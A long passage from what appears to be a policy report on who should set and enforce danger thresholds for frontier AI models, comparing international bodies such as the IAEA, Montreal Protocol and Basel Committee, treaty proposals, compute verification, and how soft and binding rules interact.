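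As a last step, a developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul a designation, and the EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The decision normally stays in force during a challenge. European judges tend to give the Commission some latitude on complex technical assessments. They would look for a clear error, an unfair procedure or missing reasons, and would be unlikely to redo the evaluation themselves.

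The Commission's powers to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. A dispute over a fine could hardly have gone through the courts in the four months since, so this procedure has the shortest record of the six, although it is the most complete. The Commission also investigates, decides and fines, even though it wants European companies to succeed in AI and is under American pressure not to burden American ones.

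### Which questions the bodies settle

The table compares the six bodies on the four things that parties to a threshold have to agree on: where it lies, how to measure against it, whether someone has crossed it, and what happens if they have.

| Body | Decision rule | Way out | Contested decision | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol parties | Consensus, else two-thirds with a majority in each group | Leave the treaty | HCFC cuts, 2007; binding in under eight months | All four, though penalties are mild |
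| Commission on Narcotic Drugs | Simple majority (1961); two-thirds of members (1971) | None (1961), partial (1971), or review by a UN council | Cannabis, 2020; 27–25–1 after 23 months | Location, crossing and legal consequences |
| IAEA Board | Simple majority | Leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Iran, 2005; 22–1–12 after 22 months | Crossing; others decide most consequences |
| Missile regime | Consensus | Issue the licence anyway | Slow drones, 2020; no consensus after two years | Location and some measurement |
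| Basel Committee | Consensus | Don't change national law | Floor of 72.5%, 2017; 21 months | Location and measurement |
| European Commission | Its own decision; Parliament or Council can block a new threshold | None for member states; developers can sue | None through the courts yet | All four, within the EU market |

The Missile Technology Control Regime and the Basel Committee show that an international threshold does not always need a binding international body. Governments agreed on numbers, used them and revised them without one. In both cases, national law made the numbers binding on exporters or banks, so enforcement depended on each state's continued willingness to provide it.

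The missile regime and the Basel Committee were weaker at deciding whether one of their own members had crossed a threshold. The missile regime had nobody to rule on Black Shaheen, and the Basel Committee's ruling on the EU changed little. The IAEA Board and the drugs Commission can reach decisions that some members strongly oppose, because a majority is enough. This seems to be the main advantage of a binding procedure. It isn't faster, since the Board took slightly longer to decide on Iran than Basel took to settle its floor, and the outvoted state may still not comply.

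Expertise mattered in every case but rarely settled a dispute alone. It worked best in the ozone regime, where the panels could show that substitutes existed and the fund could pay for them. WHO's experts had no money to offer, and the Commission rejected most of their advice on cannabis. Membership mattered at least as much as expertise. The countries that formed the missile regime in 1987 made most of the relevant missiles, and London and New York were the banking centres where foreign banks most needed access.

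The six cases compared here are not a random sample. Bodies that failed early tend to leave fewer records, and the successful regimes may have succeeded because their problems were easier.

### Where the analogies fail

The nuclear comparison has drawn the most scrutiny. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including several on an IAEA for AI, and collects the usual objections to the analogy. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital, hard to detect, and develops quickly and unpredictably. Private companies play a much larger part in developing it, and governments disagree more about its risks.

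Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful where it fails, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. The significant quantity is a good example. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and a country that gives some away has less of it, whereas model weights can be copied without removing anything from the original. Chips are closer to plutonium in this respect, which is why proposals for AI safeguards tend to focus on them. But inspectors who count chips learn how much someone could train, and very little about what the resulting model can do.

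The political differences between nuclear weapons and AI may be even greater than the technical ones. Hatz summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve the American lead. The Chinese accusation that Amodei wants a regulatory monopoly resembles that Soviet objection. If Boudreaux and colleagues' reasoning also applies to AI, a board that votes on AI models would have to wait until the United States and China feel similarly vulnerable.

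The comparisons with drugs and CFCs also have limits. The compounds in cannabis, like CFCs, have the same properties whoever tests them, so a classification can stay valid for decades. An AI model's score depends on the test harness, and its developer can make the model more capable a month later by giving it better tools. A drug-style schedule of named models would therefore need constant revision, but the Commission on Narcotic Drugs usually makes scheduling decisions once a year.

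Ozone depletion results from many countries' emissions over many years, so a methyl bromide exemption that lasts a year too long does limited harm. But a single wrong decision to allow the release of a model's weights could do serious harm on its own. Also, if a decision took eight months to become binding, more than one generation of models would appear in that time at the present pace.

Banking looks closer to AI in some ways, because a few powerful firms measure their own risk and know more than their regulators. But bank regulators can check a bank's model against records of thousands of defaults, while nobody has comparable data on catastrophes caused by AI. A bank that falls below its required capital ratio can also sell shares or cut its lending to get back above it. A developer whose model crosses a danger threshold can add safeguards, but it may have no reliable way to make the model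 less capable of the dangerous task. Someone also has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

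## The case for a binding body on AI thresholds, and the objections

Under several recent proposals, an international body would decide when a model has become too dangerous and what its developer must then do. The argument for making those decisions binding has five premises.

1. Some thresholds work only if every country with a frontier developer uses the same one.
2. Countries disagree about where to put such a threshold because it costs some of them more than others.
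3. If nobody has authority to settle the disagreement, the strongest country decides or there is no common threshold.
4. An international body could get evidence about models and training runs that all sides would trust.
5. The countries that host frontier developers would join the body and obey it.

The weakest of these at the end of 2026 is the claim that the host countries would join.

### What the proposals would let a body do

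The mildest proposal has the support of the most governments. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. The signatories want mandatory testing before deployment and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

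Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list. More than 30 countries eventually backed the statement, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. A power to convene states is useful in an emergency, but they may meet without deciding anything. The leaders also did not specify where the thresholds would lie or who would determine that a model had crossed one.

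The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025, would give its body far more power. Above a compute threshold, developers would have to accept audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause in development, but only if it found the risks unacceptable, as Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* explains. Because of this condition, a government that thinks the danger is remote would expect to lose little by signing. However, the institutes belong to governments, and an American and a Chinese institute might well disagree about whether the risks were unacceptable.

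Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligent AI, drafted the strictest agreement. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took, and require monitoring of clusters of more than 16 top-end chips. Parties would promise to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to prevent superintelligence anywhere, including in countries that never signed.

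The annotations cite the protocol against blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning a technology in advance. The precedent is real but not very encouraging, because few generals wanted blinding lasers and nobody had built an industry on them. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI makes the weaker claim that states have done similar things before "to some extent" but that the whole package would not be normal.

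Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, proposes a standards body that would certify countries and leave companies to their national regulators. He makes the proposal in a *Foreign Affairs* essay from December 2026, which Actualno's *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари* summarises. Members would write the body's standards into their own laws. The standards would include safety evaluations by third parties, a ban on models that pose serious biological risks, and strict oversight of AI systems that improve AI. International inspectors would not enter companies. Members would trade in AI technology only with countries that met the standards. In a 2023 version by Trager and several co-authors, members would also refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries and would not sell those countries specialised chips.

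Belfield combines inspection with trade. An International AI Agency would monitor national regulation, and countries without a certified regime could not import advanced chips.

| Proposal | Who decides that a model or country has crossed the line | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' call | Left open | States meet |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Network of safety institutes | The institutes can pause development |
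| MIRI draft | The treaty's limits on training, which monitors apply | Ban, with parties free to act against anyone who ignores it |
| Trager's standards body | National regulators for companies, the body for countries | Members restrict trade |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | The agency, for national regimes | No advanced chips |

### Which thresholds have to be common

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that American representatives would regulate for Americans and that other countries "should do the same", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Separate regulation works for many thresholds. The EU can require tests of any model on sale in Europe regardless of US policy, and a company that sells in both markets can follow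 the stricter rule. Differing rules raise costs, as the International Chamber of Commerce has complained, but non-binding harmonisation can address much of that problem.

National rules are a poor way to prevent the publication of dangerous model weights, because one permissive country can supply the world. They are also a poor way to limit the pace of development. Leo Gao of OpenAI, supporting the July statement by AI employees, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" (Business Standard, *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*).

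Even a rule that only some developers follow can reduce the risk of accidents, though. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance a year of a serious loss of control, and the accidents are independent. The chance of at least one is 9.6%. If three developers adopt safeguards that halve their own risk, it falls to 6.8%, and if all five do, it falls to 4.9%. Three developers therefore achieve more than half the reduction that a common rule would, but much less if the other two publish their weights or use their freedom to take over the market. A binding body needs a short list of thresholds, and testing requirements for products on sale probably don't belong on it.

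### Who pays for a threshold

Two rules that look equally strict can have opposite effects on the leading country's advantage over its nearest rival. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese ones, within Amodei's estimate of six to twelve. If both countries agree to stop at the level the Americans have reached, Chinese companies can catch up in about eight months. If the agreement instead freezes every company where it stands, the Americans keep their lead for as long as the freeze lasts. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", so he has a reason to dislike the first rule. Chinese leaders have a reason to dislike the second, since it would keep their companies behind.

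Countries without a frontier developer have their own concerns about a binding body. Chatham House finds that middle powers are less keen on strict governance because they are anxious about their access to frontier technology. The September signatories evidently had this in mind, since they asked for stronger oversight that would not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits.

In the same UN speech, Trump dismissed warnings that AI could kill everyone, but he might accept limits if he came to believe them. Even then, he and Xi would have to choose between the rule that preserves the American lead and the one that ends it.

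### Who decides when no body does

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government in effect decided whether anyone in the world could use two frontier models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. The order followed a report that security researchers at Amazon had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

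The government may have been right about the danger, but users and foreign governments had no way to find out. The policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the United States had created a licensing regime whose requirements nobody, including the administration, knew. A June executive order also set up a programme under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. The White House decided to keep the framework for these reviews secret, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

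So the strongest country does sometimes decide, and it can do so without a published threshold. But the premise is too strong as a general rule. The missile exporters and bank regulators managed without a binding body except when someone had to rule on one of their own members, and the case for a binding body is strongest for such rulings.

### Captured, slow or premature

Many people who dislike the American arrangements would dislike an international body more. Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, rejects licensing in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He doubts that one agency could understand every risk of a general-purpose technology, and he expects both the AI industry and its opponents to pressure it. He also thinks licensing would concentrate too much power. His objection is stronger against an international agency, because voters can remove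 a government but not a board of governors. A state could also use its seat on the board to slow a competitor's companies or learn their secrets.

Rasser answers the capture objection with an example from June, when one company's unvalidated claim led to another company's models being taken off the market worldwide. He thinks a statutory American agency with safeguards against capture would be harder to manipulate than officials acting without such an agency. This is a good reply for a country whose courts and legislature can oversee the agency, but an international body would need substitutes for them.

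The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* offers a possible model, although it is about American law and its author distrusts regulators. It recommends setting a clear-cut threshold of catastrophic risk and requiring the government to defend any shutdown before a judge. De Mooy cites a precedent from export control, where for decades the US government published technical limits, such as the key length of encryption software, but kept its assessment methods classified. Companies could therefore tell whether a rule applied to them. An international body could also publish its thresholds and keep the most dangerous test questions secret, with a small court to hear appeals.

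Delay is harder to prevent by design, since even the precedents took between eight months and almost two years over contested decisions. Its effect depends mostly on whether the developer can release the model while the body deliberates. Making the developer wait penalizes every company the body investigates, including those with safe models, but if the developer can publish the weights in the meantime, the ruling comes too late. A deadline would limit both problems. For example, the developer might have to wait 60 days, after which it could go ahead unless the body had found a danger. But a developer could then gain by withholding evidence until day 59, so the 60 days would have to start only when the evidence was complete.

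Some critics think it is too early to write rules. Carnegie Endowment (2025) sets out the objection that thresholds for individual models go out of date, and considers regulating the companies that build them instead. A threshold based on a company's spending on AI research would not need updating each time training became more efficient. It would show regulators which companies to supervise, but not whether a particular model was safe to release.

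*What exactly would an international AI treaty say* raises the related difficulty that a treaty has to name what it forbids. It compares many proposed AI treaties to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which banned nuclear tests and waste on one continent but did not limit the arms race. The easy prohibitions in an AI treaty may likewise do little about the catastrophe that motivates it.

*Radical Optionality* offers a partial answer by recommending measures that governments can take now without hindering innovation much, such as reporting requirements, information-gathering powers, whistleblower protections and secure channels between governments. A later body would need all of these. The risk is that governments become able to detect a danger but still have nobody who can act on it.

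### What inspectors could establish

Research on verifying computing power has become fairly encouraging. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, and still finds that states could probably verify many agreements without speculative advances. They could verify some with existing hardware, while others would require major investment in new equipment. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also considers that states can verify the amount and allocation of computing power now or soon.

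How easily inspectors could find a forbidden training run depends on the threshold. For a rough calculation, suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training.

| Size of training run | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10^25 operations | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
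| 10^24 operations | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

A 40-megawatt data centre is hard to hide from satellites or the local electricity company, but 290 chips would fit in an ordinary commercial building. This is why the MIRI draft has to require monitoring of such small clusters. Sixteen chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. A stricter threshold therefore requires much more intrusive inspection, and inspectors would also have to trace chips that owners had already bought.

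States can now find large data centres and estimate roughly how many advanced chips a country has. It is harder to verify that a known data centre ran only the training its owner declared. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the equipment for this, and a state that suspects its rival of tampering will want a lot of testing before it relies on the results.

The blogger josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, separates methods that a government can use alone from those that need the other side's cooperation. With the first kind, the US and China can start watching each other's data centres without signing an agreement, and may learn enough to judge whether an offer of inspections is serious.

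In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed building the restriction into the chips. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviews two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models for perhaps ten years and would instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Inspectors could then concentrate on a few chip factories. But the chips already in data centres could still train models, so somebody would have to account for them, and a state outside the agreement might build its own factories.

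Inspectors need access to a model to test its capabilities, and even full access doesn't solve the problems with scoring and concealed abilities. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, focus on process instead, arguing that states can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify, report and independently audit. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and restricted access to the weights. These checks would catch a negligent developer, but they would not settle a disagreement between honest experts about whether the model had crossed a threshold.

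A body could therefore get trustworthy evidence about large training runs fairly soon if states paid for it, but its findings about capability would depend on judgement for much longer.

### The American position

The US government has repeatedly rejected a global body. In February 2026 Kratsios said that the United States "totally rejects global governance" of AI, as Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reports. In September he told the Security Council that American measures were "not a reason to pause" development or constrain it with new global structures, according to News' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). The measures he cited were the government's work with companies to test new models and its clearinghouses for coordinating repairs to vulnerable software.

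The leading country has serious reasons to object to a global regulator. Most of the companies the regulator restrained would be from that country, yet it would have only one vote among many. Other members could vote for delay partly to give their own companies time to catch up. If a bad rule led to lost jobs or weaker security, the country's voters could hold their own legislators accountable but not foreign delegates. And if AI is as militarily important as its developers claim, losing the lead to a rival that cheats could be worse than many of the accidents a regulator would prevent.

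The argument is weaker on what should replace the global body. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* calls by its other name, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce these promises in court. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* complains that no agency is responsible for judging whether the companies keep their promises, and that no thresholds define a breach.

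The same article reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force on superintelligence, expects the government to use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Although the accord is voluntary, the companies face penalties without knowing what would trigger them.

American companies have been more receptive than their government. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes the heads of major AI firms pleading with the UN to set controls on their technology. The November elections gave Democrats at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Wiblin's count in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Wiblin also cites polling in which four in five Americans want to keep safety rules even if they slow development. But overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which Wiblin thinks would be hard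 to get at today's level of concern.

A treaty is harder still because it would also need 67 votes if every senator took part, including at least 11 from outside the Democratic party. The Senate can't approve a treaty unless the president submits it. Unless Trump changes his mind, the United States is unlikely to join a treaty body before his term ends in January 2029.

### The Chinese position

China says it wants global governance of AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussions within the UN on an international institution for AI. It also calls for testing systems according to their level of risk and for giving developing countries an equal voice. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 backs the UN's scientific panel and dialogue and proposes sharing information about threats. At the Security Council meeting in September 2026, China again called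 for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

In these documents, China also insists on respect for national sovereignty and criticises exclusive groups and technological barriers, by which it plainly means the chip controls. It does not offer in either document to admit foreign inspectors to Chinese data centres, or accept that a majority of states could rule against a Chinese developer. The World AI Cooperation Organization that China wants to found need not have such powers. Völkerrechtsblog discusses functions the organisation might take on, including incident reporting, coordinating enforcement and transferring technology to developing countries, but China has not committed to these.

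Because Washington has ruled out a global institution, Beijing can praise the idea without saying how much inspection it would accept. China did not sign the September call either, although the leaders asked only to explore such a body. China's response to a specific American offer of inspections on both sides would reveal far more about its intentions than another UN speech will.

### Penalties, detection and staying out

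Heavy penalties meant to make up for weak inspection also frighten states that intend to comply, since the body may wrongly condemn them. The restraint table can illustrate this. In it, each state gets 3 if both comply and 2 if both race openly, while a state that cheats as the other complies gets 4.

Suppose the body imposes a penalty F whenever it finds a breach. It catches a cheat with probability p and wrongly condemns an honest member with probability e. Cheating doesn't pay if

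3 − eF ≥ 4 − pF, which means F ≥ 1 / (p − e).

Joining is better than an open race if

3 − eF ≥ 2, which means F ≤ 1 / e.

The next table assumes that the body wrongly condemns an honest member 10% of the time.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Smallest penalty that deters cheating | Value of honest membership | Worth joining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20 | 1.0 | No |
| 30% | 5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 60% | 2 | 2.8 | Yes |

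With these payoffs, no penalty can both deter cheating and attract members unless the body is at least twice as likely to condemn a cheating state as an honest one. Better detection makes cheating less attractive and allows a smaller penalty, which makes membership more attractive. A heavy penalty also discourages a government from joining if it worries that it will have to break the rule in an emergency.

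Inspection harms a state when inspectors learn its secrets. At a 60% chance of detection, membership is worth 2.8 to a state, so it would tolerate inspections that reduce that value by up to 0.8.

The calculation assumes that a state which refuses to join faces an open race. If the others restrain themselves without it, the outsider's payoff is 4, and the members would have to impose trade restrictions that reduce that payoff by at least 1.2 to make joining worthwhile. Trager and Belfield both include such restrictions. The restrictions work only if the outsider needs to buy from the members or sell to them.

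### A club of willing states

Trager sees little hope for now that the United States and China will agree to a binding treaty on the pace of development, so he proposes a body that a summit declaration could create within months. His model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded by declaration in 1989 to combat money laundering. It evaluates countries instead of banks and puts those with serious gaps on a grey or black list. Its standards are soft law, but being listed has severe consequences because banks then avoid business with the country. About 200 jurisdictions now apply the standards.

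The countries an AI body would most need to influence are also the main suppliers, which makes them difficult to list. The task force has put many small economies on its grey list but never the United States, even though its 2016 evaluation rated American rules on company ownership non-compliant. If an AI body listed the United States, its members would have to give up the best American models, and their own companies would object. Listing might do more to restrain a country like the United Arab Emirates, which has money and data centres but needs foreign chips.

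A club led by the United States would have more leverage. Chips for Peace, a plan set out in Lawfare, would have the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe systems widely, and coordinate to stop countries outside the club from undercutting them. Frontier executives already joined the G7 leaders at their table in Évian in summer 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). But China would treat such a club as containment, with some justification, and would have more reason to build its own chips, which would gradually erode the leverage the club depended on.

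Governments put forward several other plans at the UN in September. Türkiye suggested a UN convention, and Singapore proposed a framework convention to which states could add more specific agreements. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) recommends a hybrid of this type, with a wide scope but specific obligations where states already agree. That would allow quick progress on incident reports and evaluation, but it would not help much with thresholds, because states don't yet agree about them.

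### A bilateral agreement

An agreement between the United States and China could cover nearly all frontier development, and two governments can negotiate faster than 193. It could set binding thresholds and leave disputes to a joint commission, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with complaints under their arms treaties. The US-Soviet commission could clear up misunderstandings, but neither government could outvote the other, so a serious dispute ended in a bargain, a stalemate or withdrawal.

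For AI, that might still be the best arrangement the two governments would accept. Each would keep a veto over findings against itself, which answers much of the American objection to a global regulator. But the countries most exposed to an accident would have no say, and the two governments might set a threshold just above the level of the models their own companies were about to release.

### Mutual recognition

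Under mutual recognition, each country makes its own determinations and accepts those of its partners. Rasser wants his proposed American agency to move towards this with allies. Mutual recognition would spare developers a separate review in each country, and no government would have to submit to an international body.

If several agencies can approve a model, developers may also be tempted to seek out the most lenient one. Suppose five agencies each clear a dangerous model by mistake 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that can apply to each in turn until one approves has a 41% chance of getting the model cleared. Assigning each developer to a single home agency would bring this back to 10%, but the home government would then be judging a company it values for its taxes and military uses. Partner governments could reduce the risk of bias by sending testers to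 join the review, with the right to publish a dissent.

Allies that already test models together could probably make this work. The United States and China would first have to trust each other's safety institutes, and neither currently publishes enough about how it makes decisions for the other to trust it. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared non-proliferation, verification and an international monopoly on advanced AI, and concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible. Two years later, verification has better technical support, but the United States and China, which would both have to submit to it, are not much closer to accepting it.

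## How soft and binding rules support or weaken each other

The EU, California and New York have binding rules on frontier models, and dozens of governments and companies have also signed soft commitments. Governments can use one kind of rule to strengthen the other, or to get around it.

### Alternatives, complements and antagonists

Shaffer and Pollack distinguish three relations between hard and soft law. The two are alternatives when states choose one or the other for a particular task, a choice Guzman and Meyer try to explain. They are complements when one builds on the other, as when a declaration prepares the ground for a treaty or guidelines spell out what a vague treaty requires. They are antagonists when states that dislike an existing rule promote a new one to undermine it. By the time of their paper, scholars had written a great deal about the first two relations but very little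 about the third.

Whether soft and binding rules are likely to support or weaken each other depends on how strongly states disagree about who should bear the burden, and on how many forums deal with the subject. Political scientists call a set of overlapping forums, none ranked above the others, a regime complex.

| | Weak distributive disagreement | Strong distributive disagreement |
|---|---|---|
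| **One forum** | Complements | Possibly antagonists, though states that benefit from the old rule can often block a new one |
| **Several overlapping forums** | Possibly complements, with some confusion because members and voting rules differ | Probably antagonists |

Shaffer and Pollack's hypotheses mostly concern powerful states, by which they usually mean the United States and the EU. When these agree on a policy, soft law tends to develop gradually into hard law. The rules on ozone and on bribing foreign officials both started as soft law and became treaties once EU members were convinced that hard law was worthwhile. When powerful states disagree, each takes its preferred rule to the forum where it is most likely to win. Shaffer and Pollack expect this to make soft forums less flexible, because members start to bargain as if they were writing hard law, and hard rules less clear, because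 judges have to consider a competing text.

Weaker states use the same tactic. After the WTO's agreement on intellectual property required them to protect drug patents, developing countries obtained declarations on access to medicines from UN human rights bodies and the World Health Organization. In 2001 they got the WTO's members to declare that the agreement should be interpreted to support public health. But powerful states are usually better at this, partly because only they can negotiate treaties with dozens of countries one at a time. When a state wants to counter an existing rule, Shaffer and Pollack expect it to choose hard law if it is sure of its interests and has enough allies, and soft law otherwise.

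An agreement between powerful states can also fail when people who had no part in negotiating it have to carry it out. In 1998, Indonesia reformed its bankruptcy law as a condition of loans from the International Monetary Fund. The indebted companies and many of the private banks, which nobody had consulted, frustrated the reforms in practice. AI developers could likewise frustrate a safety agreement written only by diplomats.

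Shaffer and Pollack criticise other scholars for mostly studying cases in which the United States and the EU agreed. Their own main cases have the opposite bias, because they are disputes between the same two powers on which the WTO's court could rule. Their argument therefore applies best where someone can use a soft standard in a legal dispute, as happened with food, but no international court rules on the safety of AI models.

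### How food standards became a trade dispute

The Codex Alimentarius Commission writes international food standards, such as how much of a veterinary drug may remain in meat. Two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and WHO, founded it in 1963. For three decades, food specialists from governments and industry did most of the work, and an American official later said that following Codex had been like "watching the paint dry or the grass grow". The standards were voluntary during that period, so a government that disliked one could ignore it.

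Codex food standards are voluntary in name, but since the WTO's agreement on food safety took effect in 1995, a government that ignores one can lose a lawsuit over it. The agreement requires WTO members to base their food rules on international standards, including those of Codex, and a rule that conforms to a Codex standard is presumed to comply with WTO law. A country may set a stricter limit, but must justify it with a scientific assessment of the risk if another member sues.

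The United States used this almost at once. The EU had banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. In July 1995, at the first Codex session after the WTO's creation, the American delegation asked for a secret ballot on limits for such hormones, and the limits passed by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The United States then brought a WTO complaint that the European ban was not based on the Codex standard. The EU lost in 1998 but kept the ban, and the next year the United States imposed retaliatory tariffs on European goods.

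Governments also began to send more officials from foreign, trade and similar ministries to Codex meetings. Shaffer and Pollack cite a study by Frode Veggeland and Svein Ole Borgen, who counted 10 such officials at one Codex committee in 1992, 32 in 2000 and 41 in 2001.

The US restricted genetically modified products only if a scientific assessment showed a risk, while the EU wanted to be able to restrict them before the science was settled. WTO law favoured the American approach, so the EU turned to the UN's biodiversity convention, where it helped to create a more precautionary protocol on biosafety that came into force in 2003. American negotiators wanted a clause preserving their WTO rights, and the preamble says that the protocol does not change rights under existing agreements. It also says that the protocol is not subordinate to other agreements, and an EU representative said that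 the two clauses "cancel each other out".

Both sides also took the argument to Codex, where committees worked on precaution, labelling and the tracing of genetically modified ingredients. The results mostly hid the disagreement without resolving it. In 2003 the United States sued at the WTO, and the panel did not issue its report, which ran to more than a thousand pages, until September 2006. It found that the EU had unduly delayed approvals and that bans by individual member states were not based on a risk assessment. It did not decide whether modified foods were safe.

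Shaffer and Pollack think the biosafety protocol helped make the panel cautious, even though the panel ruled that the protocol did not apply because the United States was not a party to it. They admit that nobody can know what influenced the panel. Courts often decide difficult cases on narrow grounds anyway, so the ruling is weaker evidence that hard law softened than the committee figures are that soft law hardened.

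Ractopamine is a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. After years of argument, Codex voted in July 2012 to allow residues of up to 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle, with higher limits for liver and kidney, according to UN News (2012). WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* confirms the count of 69 to 67, with seven abstentions. A joint committee of independent experts had judged that residues at these levels would not affect human health. But the EU's food safety authority had concluded there was too little data to set a limit, as the European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) pointed out.

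Trade interests were strong on both sides. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* called the result a big win for American, Brazilian and Canadian trade interests, because the limit made it easier to challenge importers' bans. The EU had prohibited imports of meat produced with ractopamine since 1996, and it kept its ban. In October the Council of the EU (2012) regretted that Codex had adopted the standard by a two-vote majority instead of by consensus. The American delegation wrote in USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) that the same session had affirmed the importance of science.

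The WTO agreement doesn't explain all of this. Codex rejected limits for growth hormones in 1991, before the agreement existed, although trade negotiators were already drafting it. Mad cow disease also made food safety much more political in the 1990s. And most of Codex's work went on as before. The 2012 session that split over ractopamine also adopted more than 20 new standards. Legal weight seems to have made bargaining tougher mainly over products on which exporters and importers already had opposing interests.

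A similar change could happen to AI testing. The institutes in the International Network found it easy to compare methods when no duty depended on a score. If a law required developers to delay releasing any model that scored above a certain level, governments would have more reason to send trade officials to the meetings. Each government would favour the test harness and scoring rule that suited its own companies.

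Lawmakers can limit this by choosing how the law refers to a test. If a law names a specific version, testers can improve the method without changing anyone's obligations, but the legal version soon goes out of date. A law that automatically adopts the latest version stays current, but then every technical meeting becomes a negotiation over the law. Because methods for testing frontier models can go out of date within months, a regulator could adopt each new version by a quick decision of its own. Arguments over costs would then take place before the regulator, and the testers could concentrate on measurement.

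### Voluntary texts that became AI law

Soft law has also complemented binding law in AI. Villalobos and Maas describe how hundreds of non-binding statements of AI ethics led to recommendations by the OECD in 2019 and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 2021. The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention followed in 2024 as the first binding instruments.

The clearest borrowing is the definition of an AI system. The European Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, defined AI by a list of techniques that included ordinary statistical methods. In November 2023 the OECD revised its own definition, partly with the EU's law in mind. The final Act closely follows the OECD's wording, describing a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Council of Europe's convention uses nearly the same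 words. Companies that sell in several countries benefit from a common definition, and no major power stood to lose much from this one, so Shaffer and Pollack would expect soft and binding rules to support each other here.

Safety frameworks also began as voluntary promises, which companies made in Seoul. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to write such a framework, define levels of risk, and state what they will do at each level. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show some other way that it meets its binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

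A signatory can point to the code as evidence that it complies with the Act, but under the Act only formal European standards carry a full presumption of compliance. Companies therefore have good reason to fight over how those standards are drafted, even though nobody will have to use them. The WTO's food agreement contains a similar presumption.

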